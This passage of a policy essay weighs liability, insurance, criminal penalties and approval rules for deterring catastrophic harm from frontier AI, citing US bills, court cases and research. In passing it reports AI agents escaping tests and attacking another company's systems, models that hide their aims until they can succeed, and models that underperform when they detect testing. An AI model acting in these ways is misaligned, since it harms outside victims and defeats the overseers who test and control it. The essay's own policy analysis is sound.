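If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a developer with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm can expect about ten near misses. If it had to pay $10 billion for each one, it would expect to pay $100 billion in total, which equals the expected harm. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that.

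| Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed per near miss for a $10 trillion catastrophe | Largest catastrophe covered if the company can pay $20 billion each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $20 trillion |
| 100 | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $200 billion |

If there are ten near misses per catastrophe, a single award would take everything the company could pay, and the scheme could not adequately deter larger harms. Weil accepts this limit and says governments may need to require approval before release if warning shots are rare. The AI systems whose release most needs deterring may give the fewest warnings, because a capable system with hidden aims could behave well until it had a chance to succeed.

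The table also assumes that every near miss leads to a successful suit. If only a quarter do, each award has to be four times as large. A developer facing a $10 billion award also has a strong reason to hide a near miss.

US constitutional law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Under this guideline, a court could award less than $100 million in punitive damages for a $10 million loss, about a hundredth of the $10 billion in the example. Courts may consider harm that could have happened but didn't, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Supreme Court limited this to potential harm to the person suing, and said that a jury can't punish a company directly for harm to others. In a near miss, almost all the potential harm is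 to others. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that was careful but unlucky could often avoid them.

Legislators could partly solve this problem by creating a civil penalty for near misses, payable to the state, but someone would still have to estimate the risk. If one expert says that an escaped agent had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the penalty should be $10 million. If another says 1 in 1,000, it should be $1 billion. Weil says that research into measuring such risks should be a priority. Until that research succeeds, the penalty would depend heavily on which expert the court believed.

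### What insurers could add

Insurance is the usual answer to the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer can pay when the company that caused the harm can't. But it can also make accidents more likely, because a company whose insurer covers its losses has less reason to avoid them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect safety practices, and refuse to cover customers who ignore their conditions. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

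Trout tested whether frontier developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many smaller start-ups probably couldn't. OpenAI's survival was uncertain because it would have depended on whether investors put in more money or pulled out. Trout concluded that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay the damages a court awards, was not the industry's main problem, and admits being surprised by this after previously arguing the opposite.

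The figures date from mid-2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. At the $1.4 trillion valuation used earlier, $20 billion would be less than 1.5% of its value, so the finding is probably stronger now for the largest start-ups.

This doesn't contradict Weil, who is worried about much larger harms. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, not as an upper limit on the damage from a catastrophe. A developer that can pay for a $20 billion accident may still be unable to pay for a $10 trillion one. Insurers couldn't cover the difference either, since by Trout's figures all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion for every kind of loss.

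Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share and the founders' optimism matter more. This is another reason to doubt that a company's assets explain how it behaves. It is only an intuition, but it counts against expecting money damages alone to slow the race.

Insurance could help when a developer's executives are too optimistic about the risk, because the developer pays premiums before any disaster happens. Suppose a developer buys $20 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1% annual chance of happening. The premium must be at least $200 million a year. If a safeguard halves the risk and the insurer halves the premium in return, the developer saves $100 million a year, even if its executives are sure that no disaster will happen. But if the disaster would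 cost $10 trillion, the safeguard is worth $50 billion a year to society, 500 times what the developer saves.

Developers currently have little insurance against catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit payment for any single claim. Trout recommends a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Members of a mutual would share the cost of each other's disasters, so each would have a reason to object if another neglected safety. A mutual is therefore one of the few ways liability could restrain all the competitors together.

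### The precedent of nuclear power

The United States already has a scheme of this kind for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the country's operators contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion, the limit of the operators' liability.

The scheme guarantees victims a large fund even if the operator responsible goes bankrupt. But it does little to deter the worst accidents. If an AI developer had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm and an industry fund capped payments at $16 billion, the industry would expect to pay $160 million, compared with $10 billion for the uncapped company in Shavell's problem. Weil therefore rejects a cap for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims and not to prevent disasters.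 Trout has argued elsewhere that developers should face strict but limited liability for a narrow class of AI catastrophes, and that victims should be able to sue only the developer.

Whether a cap is acceptable depends on what else restrains the industry. Nuclear operators' liability is capped, but they need a licence to build or run a reactor, and federal inspectors check how they run it, so the public doesn't rely on damages to keep reactors safe. Weil points out that this combination of a cap and detailed rules has almost entirely stifled nuclear power, and that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a frontier model. For AI, a cap without licensing would be worse than either uncapped liability or a cap with licensing, because it would remove much of the deterrent without replacing it.

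### Proposals to change who pays

Most of the recent proposals in the United States would make suits against developers easier to win, in different ways.

A plan from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. When he announced it, Hawley said that developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. The plan would settle who is responsible for an agent's attack, but a victim would still have to prove fault.

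Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems, settling the dispute over whether they are products. The federal government, the states and private parties could sue under it. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect from an accident if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind and this one was not caused solely by something else. This resembles Lior's example of the car at the red light.

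The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months, so the bill would cover some of the gradual damage that California's definition leaves out. It would also cancel contracts in which smaller companies agree to cover a frontier developer's liability, and make developers that publish their model weights responsible for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

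The bill would work best for disasters costing between $1 billion and a few tens of billions, which a large developer could pay for. Its strictest rule applies to larger disasters, which companies are least able to pay for. It also does nothing about near misses, since the Hugging Face attack and Weil's clinical trial would fall far below its thresholds.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November 2026, has a wider rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would fill the gap left by employer liability and the hacking statute, because it would apply even if nobody at the company intended the attack. Hugging Face's case would be much simpler under such a rule. As described, though, the rule might not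 cover a model that does exactly what a terrorist asks, since the user intended the action.

Other proposals would remove some legal pressure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another that would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers but also replace state rules. This could still strengthen deterrence if the federal claims are easier to win than the state penalties they replace. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would let states keep stronger protections. Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs,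 2026).

Some developers have favoured a narrower form of liability. According to Weil, Anthropic proposed in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047 that a developer should share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to a catastrophe. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough while basic safety problems remain unsolved, and that waiting for a catastrophe is useless if nobody survives to sue. Congress can also abolish liability that an industry dislikes, as it largely did in 2005 for gun makers whose products are used in crimes.

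In Europe, a new product liability directive takes effect in December 2026 and will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says the recent incidents have renewed calls for an AI liability law, partly because they raised the question of who should pay for harm a model causes during testing, before it is on sale.

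None of the American proposals is law yet. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Until Congress acts, the next company that finds someone else's AI agent in its systems will probably have to prove negligence.

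## Criminal penalties for individuals

Fines and damages come out of a company's money, so its shareholders bear most of the cost. The people who decide to skip a test or keep to a release date may lose very little. Criminal law can punish those people directly, including with prison terms, which they can't pass on to their employer.

### Why fining the company may not be enough

Suppose again that breaking a safety rule gains a developer a month's lead worth $1.4 billion. The fine is $4 billion and the chance of punishment is 50%, so the company expects to lose $600 million by breaking the rule and would do better to obey. But the executive who makes the decision owns 0.1% of the company and will receive a $2 million bonus if the model comes out on time. Their share of the expected loss is only $600,000, so they gain by breaking the rule. A researcher who owns no shares has even less to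 fear from the fine.

A board could reclaim an executive's bonuses after a violation, but it has little reason to if it wants to win the AI race. The state could fine the executive personally, but only up to what that person owns. Polinsky and Shavell would add prison once the fine reaches that limit. Most employees of a trillion-dollar company would reach it quickly, even though the company itself is far from it.

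The Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker cheated on tests of its diesel cars, shows how little of the damage an individual may pay. According to MOZ's *Dieselskandal* (2026), Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, was to pay €4.1 million under a deal, about 1.4% of the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him. The shareholders' approval of that deal has since turned out to be invalid. Insurance can reduce an executive's share further, but it can't take the place of a prison sentence. Germany's highest civil court re-examined settlements between Volkswagen and its managers' liability insurers in 2025, according to MTR Legal's *Federal Court of Justice declares liability settlements in the VW diesel scandal*.

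### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. A person acts with intent if they mean to bring about the result. They are reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without good reason. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent, and criminal law often doesn't punish negligence.

American food and drug law goes further. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of a company's violation without knowing about it. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, the agency's inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. When they returned in March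 1972, conditions had improved, but some of the food was still contaminated.

Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". A jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted him without finding that he had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court restored the conviction, with three justices dissenting.

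To convict Park, the prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. His job title alone was not enough. He could have argued that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. If a defendant offers evidence of that, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The letter about Philadelphia helped to show that Park already knew he couldn't rely on his subordinates.

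The justices wanted penalties to reach individuals because a company can act only through people. They also recalled that Congress did not want companies to treat the law's penalties as a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". The Haifa day-care study raises the same worry about fines. Park paid only $250, but the statute allowed up to a year in prison for a first violation and up to three years for a violation that was repeated or meant to deceive.

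The doctrine's main attraction for frontier AI is that executives can't protect themselves by avoiding bad news. If the law punishes only recklessness, an executive who never hears a warning has a defence, so executives have a reason to discourage warnings. Under the Park standard, an executive with authority over testing would want to hear about every weakness in time to fix it. A safety manager who asked for better monitoring and was overruled could argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and so would have good reason to put the request in writing.

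But the doctrine only determines who is responsible for a violation. Legislators would first have to criminalize careless testing of dangerous models, which California's SB 53 does not do. They would also have to decide whether it is fair to imprison someone who did not know about the danger. They could compromise by reserving prison for recklessness, and fining officers who merely failed to prevent a violation or banning them from running an AI company.

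### When a model does what nobody intended

Criminal law is hard to apply when a model breaks into an outside system during a test, because there may be no human who intended the break-in. The main US hacking statute generally requires intentional access, which is already an obstacle to a civil suit over the Hugging Face attack. A prosecutor would also have to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a victim who sues only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not.

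The result depends heavily on which mental state the law requires:

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove about a manager | How it applies to an escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | They meant the model to enter the outside system | Almost always fails |
| Recklessness | They knew there was a substantial risk of this and took it without good reason | Depends on which warnings reached them |
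| Negligence | A careful manager would have noticed the risk | A badly configured test might be enough |
| Responsible officer | They had the authority to prevent it and didn't | Their knowledge doesn't matter |

The employees' emails to OpenAI's executives would be important evidence of recklessness. But warning that monitoring is poor is not quite the same as warning that agents will attack another company, and the executives could say they had thought an escape very unlikely. Anthropic's incidents would be even harder to prosecute under this standard. Anthropic says the models had internet access by mistake, so the people running the tests may not have known there was a risk to disregard.

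Legislators could avoid the question of what a model intended by defining the crime in terms of what people do. For example, they might make it an offence to switch off a model's safeguards against hacking and then run it unmonitored with a route to the internet. Staff know whether they have done these things. The law would need careful wording to avoid banning tests that reveal dangers, because testers, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, sometimes have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

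A threat of prison could also make companies more secretive, as large fines can. An engineer who might go to prison if an AI escapes has a strong reason not to report the escape. The law could be lenient towards people who report promptly and keep its longest sentences for those who hide an incident.

### The scientist who edited embryos

He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies. The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail* reports that just over a year later, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. All three pleaded guilty, and He was out of prison by April 2022.

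The case shows that a state can quickly imprison a scientist for a dangerous experiment, even under a law written for something else. The rules already in place did not deter him. According to Chemistry World, the court found that the three had knowingly broken those rules in pursuit of fame and wealth. He could become famous only by publicizing the experiment, which more or less ensured that he would be detected. But an AI developer that secretly uses a dangerous model to speed up its own research can benefit without telling anyone.

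It is harder to say whether He Jiankui's sentence deterred other scientists. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes in embryos and says it may be time to reconsider the ban. The startup is testing its technology on cells, which suggests that the ban holds back the creation of gene-edited babies more than the research leading to it. But the reason could be American law, investors' caution or the immaturity of the technology rather than He's punishment.

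He Jiankui's punishment also didn't make Chinese gene-editing research in general careful or open. Qiu (2026), in *What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, describes a girl who died within days of receiving an experimental treatment in March 2025. Her hospital had approved the treatment before seeing results that showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys. The researchers later published their preclinical findings without mentioning her death. A scientist lost his job over the case, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. Because the case involved treating a patient rather than editing an embryo, it doesn't show that He's sentence failed to deter embryo editing. It suggests that jailing one notorious scientist has limited influence on people who do somewhat different work and expect nobody to find out.

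### The Volkswagen managers

Volkswagen's case is closer to that of a frontier developer, because the offenders were managers in a large company under commercial pressure. The cheating came to light in September 2015. Almost ten years later, in May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers of fraud. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, gives the sentences:

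- Four and a half years in prison for the manager who had led the development of diesel engines.
- Two years and seven months in prison for the manager who had run drive electronics.
- A suspended sentence of one year and three months for the most senior of the four, who had sat on the brand's development board.
- A suspended sentence of one year and ten months for a former department head.

An appeal against these verdicts was still pending in late November 2026, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. The same court had just begun another trial of six former managers and employees, with hearings planned until December 2028. American courts moved faster and sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017.

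A punishment deters much less if it comes ten years later. If a manager cares 10% less about a punishment for each year it is delayed, four and a half years in prison starting a decade from now deters them about as much as 19 months starting today. Ten years is also long enough for a race in frontier AI to be won or lost. The manager may reasonably expect to be rich by then, or believe that AI will have changed the world so much that an old prosecution hardly matters.

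The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, was due to stand trial with the four, but the court suspended his case because of his health. He denies responsibility. The convicted managers called themselves scapegoats, according to boerse.de's *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*. If AI prosecutions also stopped at the engineers, the people who choose the release dates would have little reason to change them. The Park doctrine is useful here because it bases liability on a person's authority rather than on who wrote the code.

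Fraud was already a crime when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and the threat of prison did not prevent it. The case is weak evidence that such threats fail, because the managers they do stop never appear in court. If carmakers are more honest today, the prison terms may not be the reason, since the scandal also cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion by its own estimate.

### Certainty matters more than severity

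In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence in 2010 that harsher punishment deters strongly, and very substantial evidence that certainty does. Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, so the delay in Braunschweig probably weakened deterrence more than the length of the sentences did.

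In the deterrence condition, the certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable. A 20% chance of two years in prison and a 4% chance of ten years both amount to an expected 0.4 years. Nagin's findings imply that the first threat deters more. One likely reason is that a prison sentence of any length would end most executives' careers, so the tenth year adds much less deterrence than the first. Another is that people who don't expect to be caught give little thought to the sentence.

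Much of this research concerns ordinary crime, where police patrols strongly affect the chance of arrest. Executives may respond differently. Their lawyers can tell them what sentence they risk, which could make severity matter more, but they may also be more confident that those lawyers will help them avoid punishment. The studies of corporate crime discussed earlier found that laws alone had little effect and combinations of measures did better, which is consistent with the view that detection is essential. A legislature with limited political capital would therefore do better to pay for inspectors and require developers to keep secure records of their tests than to raise a maximum sentence from five years to ten.

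### Paying informers out of the fines

Paying people who report violations can raise the chance of detection. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a general system in which the violator's fine goes to whoever exposes the crime. Everyone would also have to carry insurance that pays their fines. An insurer that suspected a customer of working on banned AI, perhaps because the customer had bought a lot of AI chips, would charge more. Even a suspicion too weak for a court could therefore make the work more expensive.

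In a large project, many people know enough to report it. Suppose each of them independently has a small chance of doing so, and a bounty raises that chance from 2% to 10%:

| People who know of the violation | Chance that someone reports it, without a bounty | With a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

Colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only approximate. But a developer could avoid exposure only if very few people knew, and it is hard to train a frontier model with five people. Fear of informers could slow the work even if nobody reported anything.

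A milder version already exists in American finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Such bounties work best alongside large fines. A 30% share of the $1 million maximum fine in SB 53 would be $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk their career. The same share of a $2.8 billion penalty would be $840 million, enough to tempt almost anyone.

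Larger bounties create a greater risk of abuse. Someone might fabricate evidence, or threaten to report the developer in order to extort money. If the fine grows with the violation, an employee who notices a problem in March may let it grow until June before reporting it, to collect a larger bounty. A violator could also arrange for a friend to report them and share the reward, so the state would have to keep part of the fine. Paying only the first informer and punishing false reports would reduce some of these problems.

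Damage to trust within a company would be harder to repair. Safety work depends on engineers admitting mistakes to each other, and they will admit fewer if any colleague could get rich by reporting the mistakes. Bounties are therefore safer to offer for reports of deliberate violations, such as hiding a training run, than for reports of testing errors. They may also weaken a criminal case, because a jury has good reason to doubt a witness who profits from a conviction, so a prosecutor would want logs or emails as well.

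### Defining the crime

Better detection is of little use unless the law clearly defines the crime. Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence, which they describe as AI that could lead to human extinction. A crime defined by that outcome would not deter developers, because prosecutors could prove it only after the disaster. If the law allowed earlier prosecution, they would need to persuade a court that a particular model could have caused human extinction, and the developer's experts would deny it.

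A vague boundary also encourages companies to approach it. Multinational companies, for example, employ lawyers to reduce their taxes as far as the wording of the law allows, even when this defeats the law's purpose. Tax authorities can tolerate losing some revenue this way, but if a ban on dangerous AI stopped only four developers out of five, the fifth could still cause a catastrophe.

Legislators can instead prohibit measurable steps that come before the danger. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, as a significant quantity whatever its owner plans to do with it. Similarly, China made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a specific crime in 2021, whether or not the child is harmed. For AI, the threshold could be the amount of computing used in training, the number of advanced chips in one place, or a model's score on tests of whether it can copy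 itself to other computers or deceive the people in charge of it.

Each of these measures can fail. California's law defines a frontier model partly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If exceeding that threshold were a crime, a developer could stop just below it, and better methods would make models below it more capable every year. Tests of ability measure the danger more directly, but a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. A precise definition also doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. The 1994 US assault weapons ban listed gun models and features in detail but left many equally powerful hunting rifles legal.

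Defenders of broader wording reply that courts routinely handle vague terms. Juries decide, for example, whether a killer intended to kill or had reasonable grounds to fear for their life. On this view, a vague boundary is useful when the penalty is heavy, because people who might go to prison will stay well away from it. Few executives would risk ten years in prison on a clever reading of a statute, even if their company may risk a fine over its tax planning.

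This argument is stronger on deterrence than on justice. Many countries let tax authorities disregard schemes that obey the wording of the law but defeat its purpose, though the usual consequence is a tax bill. Courts demand clearer warning before they send someone to prison, and in the United States they can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to follow. Fear of an unclear boundary would also drive people away from harmless research, probably the cautious ones first.

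Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493, introduced in December 2025, shows the danger of drafting criminal penalties too broadly. It would have made it a Class A felony, the state's most serious class, to knowingly train AI either to encourage suicide or to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation. The second offence could cover almost any general-purpose chatbot. The bill concerned the treatment of users, not catastrophic risk. The main federal proposals on frontier AI rely chiefly on a regulator's power to block dangerous models.

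Legislators could combine a measurable threshold with a broader offence of deliberately evading it. It would then be a crime to split one large training run into several smaller ones to stay below a computing limit, and the developer's own plans would be evidence of its intent. A developer that was honestly unsure could ask for a ruling before training, and its executives would risk prison only if they ignored the ruling or lied to obtain it.

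## Approval before development or release

A prior approval requirement forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Governments regulate new medicines and passenger aircraft this way. Fines, damages and prison terms leave the decision to the developer and punish it afterwards if it decides badly, which may happen too late or not at all with frontier AI.

### Where punishment comes too late

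Damages deter too little when a disaster would cost more than the developer could pay. Prison terms are also limited as a deterrent, because they can't exceed the offender's remaining life.

The worst disasters might also leave no court to punish anyone. If AI escaped human control for good, the chance of punishment would be zero, so no penalty would be large enough to deter developers. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by punishing the dangerous act instead of the harm. If releasing a model without approval is an offence, prosecutors can act immediately, whether or not the model has hurt anyone.

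A third problem is that a developer's executives may underestimate the risk, even when the developer can pay and the courts still work. Suppose a release would gain a developer $1.4 billion, and a disaster would cost it $100 billion. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the developer should expect to lose $3 billion and hold back. But if its executives sincerely believe the chance is 0.3%, they expect to lose only $300 million and go ahead. To deter them, a disaster would have to cost the company more than $467 billion.

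### Ten developers and one optimist

Competition makes honest mistakes more dangerous. Suppose ten developers could each release the same kind of model. All of them care about the public, and would release it only if they thought the chance of disaster was below 1%. The true chance is 3%. Each developer makes its own estimate, and has a one-in-six chance of underestimating the danger by more than a factor of three. A developer that underestimates it by that much will release the model.

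| Developers | Chance that at least one releases the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 84% |

Even if developers' estimates of the risk are about right on average, the most optimistic developer can go ahead and expose everyone to it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Heavier penalties for causing a disaster do little to solve this problem, because the developer that goes ahead is the one that least expects to face them.

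A regulator that estimated risk no better than a single developer would lower the chance of release from 84% to 17% if it made one judgement for all ten developers. If it assessed ten applications separately and made fresh errors each time, the chance would still be 84%. A regulator that could see every developer's estimate could combine them, which would lower the chance to about 0.1% if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

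Real developers read the same research and copy each other, so they share some of their errors. This makes it less likely that one developer will be far more optimistic than the rest, but it also makes combining their estimates less useful. By the same arithmetic, a regulator can also block a model that should be released. If the true chance of disaster were a third of 1%, this might happen one time in six, whereas at least one of ten independent developers would almost certainly have released the model.

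### When rules in advance beat liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compared safety rules set in advance with liability after harm occurs. He found that rules work better when companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when they may escape a lawsuit. Liability works better when companies know much more than regulators about the risks. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is harmed.

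Suppose two developers look identical to a regulator, but a $100 million safeguard would prevent $400 million of expected harm from the first developer's model and only $20 million from the second's.

| Policy | Who adopts the safeguard | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that binds both developers | Both | $220 million |
| Liability, if developers expect to pay for all the harm | The first | $300 million |
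| Liability, if developers expect to pay for a fifth of the harm | Neither | None |

Liability works better than the rule as long as the first developer expects to pay for more than a quarter of the harm it causes. If it expects to pay less than that, it skips the safeguard, and the rule, though clumsy, does more good than the unreliable threat of a lawsuit.

Developers probably expect to pay for much less than a quarter of the harm from an AI catastrophe. The cost of running an approval system also matters less than usual because there are so few frontier developers. The strongest argument for liability is that developers know their own models best. But OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim, so its knowledge advantage over a regulator may be smaller than a carmaker's or a drug company's.

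In a second paper that year, Shavell showed that combining a safety rule with liability can be better than using either alone. The rule can then be less strict, because liability gives the most dangerous companies a reason to do more than the rule requires. An approved developer should therefore remain open to lawsuits. If approval protected it from them, liability would no longer give it a reason to look for dangers the examiners had missed.

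### How an approval system works

Lawmakers must first decide which models need approval. They usually go by the amount of computing used in training, often 10²⁶ operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, starts from that figure and adds financial tests. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Like California's fines, these duties would not reach a well-funded start-up with almost no sales. The July text also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods make small models dangerous.

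Either civil servants or private evaluators then have to test the model. Civil servants don't depend on the developer for income. Private evaluators may be able to recruit experts faster, but they want the developer to hire them again. FRONTIER would license private evaluators, called independent verification organisations. A lenient verifier could lose its whole business, because the government would have to revoke its licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. This would not apply if the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

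The decision also needs a standard. FRONTIER's verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This standard could permit enormous risks. For example, benefits of $500 billion would outweigh a 4% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, though that probability is 40 times the public's limit of 1 in 1,000 in the first section's example. The people who benefit also might not be the ones exposed to the danger.

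If the authority refuses, the developer can fix the fault and apply again, accept limits on who may use the model, or appeal. Tests of frontier models are still crude, so in many cases the evidence will be unclear and the outcome will depend on who has the burden of proof. Under full prior approval, the developer must wait until it has shown that its model is safe enough. If the government only has a power to block, the developer can go ahead unless officials show that the model is dangerous.

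### The proposals in Washington

In January 2026, Amodei wanted to begin with transparency rules. By June he thought the dangers had become clear enough to justify going further. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has to certify. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

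Several bills would give the government some power of this kind, though none is law:

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who tests | How the government stops a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Training above a computing threshold | A public agency or authorised private evaluators | It blocks or reverses the release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Private evaluators | The Commerce Department asks a federal court for an order |
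| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | It withholds approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
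| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Release of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The Energy Department | It can bar release only if the developer won't take part in testing |

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act creates a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills now under discussion, because its government evaluators would hold models to government safety standards. Its power to issue emergency orders would also take effect almost immediately, instead of after the 18-month delay.

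The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to have their models tested but would not set a standard the models must meet. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the results were alarming. The senators wanted the results to help Congress design permanent rules, so the bill is closer to compulsory research than to an approval requirement.

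#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower than Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

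Critics focused on the threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* put the 50 deaths and $1 billion in its headline and questioned whether the draft could keep a model under control. But those numbers come from California's law, and FRONTIER uses them too. The word "imminent" is a bigger limitation. A model with a 2% chance of helping someone start an epidemic over the next two years might be far too dangerous to release, but that risk would be hard to call imminent. FRONTIER's emergency orders have the same limitation.

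Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects more to the draft bill's procedure. To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the release would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, points out that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of allowing the release. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set new standards as the technology changes.

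Hashim still prefers parts of it to FRONTIER, including its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said the company will revise the wording on state laws.

### Penalties for skipping approval

A developer can ignore an approval rule like any other, so the rule needs a deterrent of its own. At the value assumed earlier, $1.4 billion a month, a day's lead is worth about $47 million. The daily penalties in the bills are much smaller. (The FRONTIER figures come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July text, which Trahan has since revised.)

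| Violation | Penalty per day | Share of a day's lead |
|---|---|---|
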